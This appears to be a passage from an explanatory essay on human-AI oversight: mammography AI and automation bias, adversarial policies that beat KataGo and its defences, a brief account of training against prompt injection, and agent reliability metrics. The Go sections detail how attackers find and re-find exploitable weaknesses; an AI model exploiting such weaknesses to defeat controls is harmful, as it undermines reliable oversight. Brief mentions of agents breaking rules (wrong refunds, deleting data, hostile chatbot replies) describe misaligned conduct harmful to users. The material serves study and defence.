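In British screening, a panel or a further reader often arbitrates when the first two readers disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens to the AI's extra detections during arbitration. They replaced the second reader with the same Google system in the records of 45,602 women, and had 22 experienced readers arbitrate in pairs where needed. Because the images were old, the researchers knew which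 women had later developed cancer.

| Share of cancers flagged | Before arbitration | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, two people | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Interval cancers, person and AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers, two people | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Next-round cancers, person and AI | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The arbitrators eliminated most of the AI's advantage by overruling it in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. They had some excuse, because in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location the AI had marked the wrong place, and in another 20 it had marked other areas as well as the cancer. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could see and the AI didn't use. In about two-thirds of those cases, the arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision. These reasons are plausible, but Meehl's warning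 against overruling formulas too often still applies.

Arbitration was still worth having. It raised specificity with the AI from 88.2 to 96.8 percent, which spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, but it also overruled correct flags by the person or the AI for about 117 women with cancer. Most of those cancers would have been hard to confirm at the time. After arbitration, the person and the AI together found 49.2 percent of all cancers, about the same as the 48.0 percent found by two people, and needed an estimated 40 percent less reading time.

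In GEMINI, by contrast, two radiologists finished their reading without seeing the AI's opinion, so they could not copy it. The AI then flagged 1,345 of the 10,889 examinations that had not led to a recall. Further review led to 55 recalls and 11 confirmed cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. Human arbitrators had already reviewed and dismissed four of the 11.

Fewer than 1 in 100 of those AI alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, and readers spent 30 seconds or less on most of them. Readers may come to distrust such alerts, as pilots can with needless collision warnings. De Vries and colleagues don't yet have follow-up data on interval cancers, so they don't know how many of the 1,290 women the reviewers cleared had cancer.

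### When the AI misleads people

Readers who see the AI's opinion before forming their own may make the opposite mistake. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. It was right on the first 10 images, to establish trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Sánchez gives the share of correct ratings:

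| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that automation bias can be large among trained specialists. It doesn't show that the bias is this large in a clinic, because the AI was fictitious and wrong far more often than a real product would be, and no patient depended on the answers.

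Readers can also be misled when the AI fails to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez summarises, ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, so they missed 61 percent of these cancers when using AI. In the invented example above, that would leave 0.4 × 0.61 = 24 percent of all cancers undetected even if the person accepted every correct alert, which is worse than the 20 percent that the person misses alone. The study was small and deliberately included many examinations that the AI got wrong, so the exact figures may not apply to routine screening.

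Very experienced readers may resist some false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The study had too few readers to overturn the mammography result. Its task was also different, because a marked spot is easier for a reader to check than a suggested rating for a whole image.

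AI can also make readers more confident without making them re-examine the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone before seeing the AI's output. When they then changed only their confidence and not their rating, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Such a reader counts as a second opinion in the records but adds very little to the AI's assessment.

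Training does not reliably protect physicians from wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Two human readers who see each other's opinions could therefore also copy each other's errors.

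### Whether the pair beats its better member

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people can recognise the mistakes of an AI that is worse than they are at the task, but not of one that is better.

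Sánchez also summarises a trial of diagnosis that fits that pattern. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more accurate one would not solve the problem if physicians still couldn't tell when to accept its advice.

Screening studies usually test an easier claim, that AI and radiologists together do at least as well as radiologists alone. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 such studies with about a million examinations. Programmes with AI detected practically the same number of cancers as those without it (ratio 1.01, 95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07) and recalled the same share of women. Where AI sorted examinations by risk, as in MASAI, recalls fell by 11 percent and first readings by 44 to 70 percent.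 Nearly all the studies simulated the AI's part using old decisions, so they could not measure automation bias or any other change in how radiologists read. In MASAI, radiologists examined real patients' mammograms knowing what the AI had decided, so its results could reflect such changes and are stronger evidence that this particular arrangement works.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills that a machine had taken over. The most direct medical evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez appraises, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent)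 in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after.

The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was not randomised. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, and the season, the workload or some other change at the centres could also have contributed to the drop. Three months is too short to tell whether the decline lasts. Even if it is real, doctors used to having help may be searching less carefully without it, a habit they could correct more quickly than a loss of skill.

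The decline also has to be set against what AI adds when it is working. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 14.4 points (from 40.4 to 54.8 percent) and 8.8 points (from 20.3 to 29.1). Let $x$ be the share of procedures done without AI. With the larger gain, the benefit and the loss cancel out when

$$14.4(1 - x) = 6.0x$$

which gives $x \approx 0.71$. With the smaller gain, $x$ is about 0.59. On these rough figures, AI would have to be missing from well over half of all procedures before patients as a group were worse off. The figures come from different hospitals, and the extra adenomas in the larger-gain trial were mostly small.

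However, patients examined without the AI would bear the whole loss. In Aberdeen, about a third of the women screened had images that the AI never received or did not process. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured skill after exposure to AI, so it isn't known whether radiologists who read mammograms with AI get worse at reading without it. A screening programme could find out by withholding the AI's output from a random sample of examinations each month and checking whether its readers miss more cancers in those samples over several years.

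## Go programs whose weakness survived three defences

Go is a good test of whether a machine far more capable than humans is also reliable. The best programs normally beat every human player, the rules are exact, and researchers can count a program's losses over thousands of games. Each game also has a definite winner within hours, whereas it can take years to discover that someone misread a mammogram. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

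KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then looks ahead:

1. From the current position, the program follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. The network evaluates that position.
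3. The program updates its estimates for the moves that led there, then starts again.

Each pass is called a "visit". After a set number of visits, the program plays a move that it has explored well and that still looks good. More visits normally mean stronger play. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

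### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. The researchers started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it improved.

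The attacker first found a trick that worked when KataGo played without search. KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9 percent of these games. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

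A new attacker trained against the repaired program found a much more serious weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it doesn't do this in time and loses the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent. It often corrects this estimate only one move before the ring is captured.

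| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but it isn't a practical fix. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate at that level was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 83 percent.

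The attacker itself plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned its method by studying its games, then won more than 90 percent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have used the ring to beat the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Because programs from different developers share this weakness, checking KataGo's moves with another Go program would be a poor safeguard.

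### Average and worst-case performance

Go players had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness in that time. A program's average performance depends on the positions it usually meets, while its worst-case performance is how well it does when an opponent chooses the positions that suit it least. Let $q$ be the share of games in which a dangerous ring appears. The program's overall loss rate is

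$$L = q\,L_{\text{ring}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a program loses 97 percent of games with a ring and 1 percent of all others. If a ring appears in one game in 10,000, the overall loss rate is 1.01 percent, which nobody would distinguish from 1 percent. But the same program loses 97 percent of its games against an opponent who can produce a ring every time. A long record of wins against ordinary opponents is therefore very weak evidence of how the program performs in the worst case.

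### Training on example positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After this training, the May 2023 network, even without search, beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But whenever the researchers trained an attacker further against a newer network, it learned to win with a slightly different ring.

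| KataGo network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins against deeper search | Extra training for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 293 GPU-days |

A GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor. The last column leaves out the compute used to train the earlier attacker that each new one started from. With that included, training the attackers took between 9 and 13 percent as much compute as training the networks they beat, according to the appendices to a longer version of Tseng and colleagues' (2024) article. Tseng and colleagues also report a 92 percent win rate in the introductions to both versions, but they don't state how much search KataGo was using.

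The attackers' win rates rose even though the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training on such positions as the May 2023 one. The researchers also changed how they trained the attackers, so the extra training may have helped, but it was not enough to remove the weakness.

The December 2023 network also had a new weakness that involved no ring. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives. The gift attacker won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, after training that used 6 percent as much compute as KataGo's. The network's input includes the moves that the repetition rule forbids, which is enough information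 to avoid the mistake. The network had plausibly learned to ignore the rule because it so rarely affects the best move.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both December attackers to its training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. That result puts the gift attacker's true win rate below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the defence against it worked well. The next variant of the ring attack still took only 293 GPU-days of extra training, about 0.7 percent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

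### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks by repeating the process themselves. They trained KataGo's 2022 network to beat the ring attacker, trained the attacker to beat the improved network, and continued for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. The final network lost a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. It was far stronger than any human at normal Go but slightly weaker than the 2022 network, which won 66 percent of the games between the two at 4,096 visits.

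The researchers then tested the defended program against attackers it had not met in training. The ninth-round attacker, which took 26 percent as much computing power to train as the defended program, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Two other attackers, trained separately from the nine rounds, took 5 and 9 percent as much. They won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. The original attacker had won 97 percent of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, so the defence gave partial protection. All three new attackers still relied on a ring.

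These attackers used 600 visits per move, so the two separately trained ones searched slightly more than KataGo did at 512. The extra search doesn't explain their success, because both still won more than half their games when the researchers cut them to 64 visits.

In rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the attackers made little progress when KataGo used even modest search, so anyone who stopped testing after round eight might have concluded that the defence had worked. The ninth attacker could beat all of those earlier versions of KataGo. The researchers think the weaker attackers had probably got stuck on poor variants of the strategy. Their failures were weak evidence of safety, like the day AECL's engineers spent failing to reproduce the Therac-25's editing fault.

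Training the defender took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack takes far less compute than finding an unknown one.

### A different network architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and the other vulnerable programs do or probably do the same. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety from local features, which could fail for a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches and can relate any patch directly to any other. The program learned by playing against itself for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans, and with deeper search it won two of three games against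 professionals.

The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. It also did poorly against other unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, so its low win rate isn't evidence that the transformer resists the attack. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The extra training took 409 GPU-days, almost three-quarters of what training the transformer took, and the attacker had already used 2,223 GPU-days.

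Tseng and colleagues also built a small position with a ring in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they replaced one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7 percent. With the ring intact and 2,048 visits, it gave White 6.5 percent, so more search solved this position.

### Why the weakness keeps returning

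The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause of the weakness. A commenter who had blamed convolutions wrote "looks like I was wrong" in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. A much deeper transformer might still avoid the weakness, but the one the researchers trained became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger at normal Go.

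Self-play is now a leading explanation for the weakness. A program that practises only against itself encounters the positions that its own style produces, and it may never learn how to handle large rings if neither side tends to build them. But the transformer also learned by self-play, so this experiment doesn't show whether the cause is self-play or neural networks in general. Tseng and colleagues proposed a test that could show which it is, training a strong program against a varied population of opponents and then attacking it, but they didn't try it.

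There is better evidence for how the weakness survives training. The attackers varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. To a person these are all the same trick, and an amateur can defeat it by capturing the stones in the middle in time. KataGo learned to handle only the variants in its training. Wang and colleagues had also found a few parts of the network that responded very differently when they changed one stone to break a ring. Training on example positions changed the same parts in a similar way, so it affected how the network processes rings, but evidently not every kind of ring.

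Failures in a trained network can therefore return because the original fault survives under slightly different conditions. The learned software in driverless taxis may have the same problem. The early-passing trick was easier to fix because programmers could state exactly when a pass was safe. Training on examples can also work when the problem is narrow. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, and its developers eventually corrected this by adding positions from that opening to its training, but rings vary far more than a single opening does.

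### Later defences

All these results concern networks released up to May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. They cite a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It handles a set of ring positions better but is still vulnerable. No newer published Go defence appears to have withstood an attacker trained specifically against it.

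Repeated attack and defence has had more encouraging results with language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained against an automated attacker became steadily better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone plants text to make a model follow the wrong instructions. They also improved on tests kept out of training. This is better evidence than success against familiar attacks, but Tseng and colleagues' test is stricter because it trains a new attacker against the finished defence.

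*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight rounds of attack and defence in simulations of a self-driving car and a humanoid robot. The defences stopped some attacks, but others still succeeded, and by rounds five and six attackers had begun to target the new defence. The eight rounds were run only once in each simulation, so it is hard to know how typical the result is.

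### What carries over to technical work

The strongest reason for caution in applying these results elsewhere is that the attackers were looking for a weakness, with a frozen copy of the program to practise on and hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to use. A mechanical fault such as a worn bearing doesn't produce readings chosen to fool a controller. Where nobody is trying to cause harm, average performance under realistic conditions is a much better guide than the 97 percent loss rate against an attacker.

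But unfamiliar situations also arise without an attacker, as when the mammogram AI would have recalled too many women after clinics bought newer equipment. Suppose a machine mishandles a situation that occurs once in a million operating hours. One machine running continuously would meet it about once in 114 years, but a fleet of 4,000 would meet it about 35 times a year.

KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning was also no use as a warning, because it usually fell too late for an operator to step in. The same could happen in a plant if the controller's confidence comes from the network that has misjudged the situation.

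Tseng and colleagues define a standard they call human robustness. A program fails it if an observer who knows everything could pick a moment to hand control to an ordinarily skilled person, who would then consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. None of the defended Go programs meets this standard. This doesn't justify giving an amateur general authority over KataGo, because a real operator has to recognise the right moment without such an observer. Amateurs who overruled KataGo whenever they disagreed with it would lose far more games than they saved. For a known weakness, an operator could be given authority only under a stated condition, such as when a large ring begins to form, but this doesn't help with weaknesses nobody has found.

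The harm also depends on what happens when the machine is wrong. A Go program can lose the whole game through one mistake and can't undo a move. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested a controller that turns wind turbines to raise a wind farm's total output. The controller did very well with accurate sensors, but an adversary that chose the sensor errors could remove nearly all of its advantage. In four of the test cases, output fell to about what the farm would produce without such steering. An operator could tolerate this serious loss of performance much more easily than an overdose or a crash.

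Engineers can also use such attacks to look for weaknesses before a system goes into service. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method, MADRID, that searches directly for situations a program handles badly, without training an opponent. Engineers testing a plant controller could limit the search to realistic faults and operating conditions. A search that finds nothing would not prove the controller safe, as the weak attackers in the Go experiments showed.

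## How consistently language-model agents perform

KataGo's worst losses came against an attacker that had searched for its weaknesses, but language-model agents can fail without an attacker, even on a task they completed an hour earlier. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites New York City's official chatbot, which gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question. Most published scores for agents come from a single run of each task, so they can't measure this inconsistency.

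In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton, tried to measure how consistently language-model agents perform. They took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where good average performance is not enough.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and score each metric from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

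| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
| | Action order | Whether it takes those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether its costs and running time stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | How well it copes when tools fail |
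| | Environment | How well it copes with renamed fields or new date formats |
| | Prompt | How well it copes with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether it succeeds 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
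| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break rules |

If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

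Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. If rewording the instructions cuts an agent's accuracy from 80 to 60 percent, its prompt robustness is 0.75.

The Brier score compares the agent's confidence $q$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the result $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a single task it is

$$B = 1 - (q - y)^2$$

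and the agent's score is again the average over all tasks.

Calibration alone is of limited use to an operator. An agent that states 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help the operator decide which tasks to check. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

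For safety, the researchers multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{compliance}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

The overall reliability score is the mean of the three dimensions other than safety, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Safety is left out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

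### The tests

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code or read files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

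The agents attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. The remaining variation comes from causes such as rounding differences and server load. They then ran the tasks under changed conditions:

- GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times, with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- The test software renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and numbers.
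- It also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 percent, through timeouts, server errors and the like.

After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund for the wrong amount.

The fault test introduces faults in 20 percent of calls, but the test software resolves most of them before they reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, it retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of faults survive all three attempts (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a failure in about 2 percent of calls.

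### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. According to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, which uses figures from an earlier draft with 14 models, accuracy on GAIA rose by 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, or one-seventh as fast. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, gives ratios of one-seventh and one-half for the two benchmarks but seems to have swapped them.

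The final version added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the current scores. Three of its 15 agents show how unevenly the metrics move:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
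| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

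Consistency and discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved least. The most accurate agent's discrimination was barely better than chance. Its outcome consistency of 0.85 means that between 16 and 23 percent of its tasks had mixed results over five runs, depending on how the runs split between success and failure. For the agent with the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, the share was between 47 and 70 percent. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

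Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three most consistent agents solved only 20 to 35 percent of the tasks.

Calibration and compliance improved most. Most agents also handled faults and changed formats well, although the fault test was mild. They handled reworded instructions less well, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search.

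Reliability improves less than accuracy from the least to the most accurate agent, though by a smaller margin than the raw scores suggest. Accuracy rises by 63 points and reliability by 16, but reliability starts much closer to its maximum. The failure rate falls by about three quarters (from 83 to 20 percent), while the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about half (from 0.31 to 0.15).

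The Brier score also rises when an overconfident agent becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is no more informative. An agent that always states 90 percent confidence would score 0.35 if it succeeded on 20 percent of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80 percent. Much of the measured gain in reliability may therefore come from higher accuracy, which makes the lack of progress in discrimination more worrying.

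An error in the formula made the outcome consistency scores in the draft too low. The formula overestimated variance by 25 percent for five pass-or-fail runs, so every task with mixed results scored zero. Readers spotted the mistake, and the scores above come from the corrected formula.

The tracker covers no model released after May 2026. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and several later models are also missing. These include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, which appear in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a ranking of agents on professional tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2, which appears on Arena, another ranking site. It is not yet known whether these models are more consistent.

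### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each average an 80 percent success rate across 100 kinds of job. Agent A always succeeds on 80 of them and always fails on the other 20, while Agent B has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt at any job. A standard benchmark would give them the same score, but over many runs A's outcome consistency would be 1 and B's would be 0.36.

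Suppose an operator has time to handle 20 of the 100 jobs. With A, the operator can take the 20 jobs the agent always fails, leaving no errors. With B, no choice of 20 is better than any other, and the agent gets about 16 of the remaining 80 wrong. The operator can therefore supervise A by dividing up the work, but someone has to check everything B does.

B has an advantage if results are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm, as with code that an automatic test can often show to be working or not. Given five attempts at a job, B would succeed at least once 99.97 percent of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), whereas A would still fail the same 20 jobs however often it tried. If there is no such test and every attempt has to succeed, B's chance of getting five in a row right is only 33 percent (0.8⁵).

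It also takes many runs to tell A and B apart. If B completes a job five times in a row, its results look the same as A's on a job that A never fails. After five successes in five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90 percent success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. Its usefulness as an assistant assumes that a person checks its work properly. Automation bias makes that doubtful, and if the agent improves to 99 percent, its failures become the kind of rare event that people tend to miss.

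### How errors add up over many steps

Agents often take dozens or hundreds of steps to finish a task. If each step fails with probability $e$, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$S = (1 - e)^n$$

With a 1 percent error rate per step, an agent completes 10 steps 90 percent of the time and 100 steps 37 percent of the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the example of 5,000 steps and described the result as "random". That understates the problem, because success over 5,000 steps is practically impossible at that error rate. To complete 100 steps 90 percent of the time, an agent would need an error rate of about 0.1 percent per step.

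Kahn describes a similar calculation for three medical AI tools that work in sequence, with accuracies of 90, 85 and 97 percent. Their combined accuracy is reportedly 74 percent, the product of the three (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97). That figure is right only if the tools' errors are independent and every error makes the diagnosis wrong. A transcription error in a patient's address, for instance, would probably not affect the diagnosis.

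Errors in an agent's steps are often correlated. If a task has ten steps and each fails independently 10 percent of the time, the agent completes the task 35 percent of the time. If the agent instead misunderstands one request in ten, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes, the error rate per step is still 10 percent, but it completes 90 percent of its tasks. Correlation can also make errors harder to correct, because running several copies and taking a majority vote doesn't help if they all misunderstand the same request.

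An agent can also notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects a share $c$ of them before they do harm, the formula becomes

$$S = \bigl(1 - e(1 - c)\bigr)^n$$

If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps, correcting 90 percent of those errors raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37 to 90 percent. For long tasks, the ability to recover can therefore matter as much as the error rate. But some errors can't be undone, as when an agent repairing a live system deletes the only copy of the data. The error rate may also rise during a long session. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones produced invented facts and hostile replies.

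Rabanser and colleagues scored whole tasks, so their results don't show how strongly errors are correlated or how often agents correct them. They list both as questions for future research.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's reliability changes with task length. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time increases. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the same measure for an 80 percent success rate.

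| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

These are METR's first estimates, both from 2025. Between the two models, the 50 percent horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80 percent horizon less than doubled. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five would have seen much less progress than the headline 50 percent figure indicates.

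Comparing the two horizons also tests the compounding formula. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80 percent horizon would be about 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon. That would be 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the measured 15, but 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, more than three times the measured 27. The likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the agent fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. A 50 percent horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails the same half of the tasks each time, as Agent A would, or a different half, as Agent B would.

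METR cautions that a horizon is not the length of time an agent can safely work alone, and that its test tasks are tidier than most real work. The estimates are also uncertain: the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours because the test set had too few long tasks. Estimates for newer models are even less certain. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and said it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

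### Objections to the Princeton results

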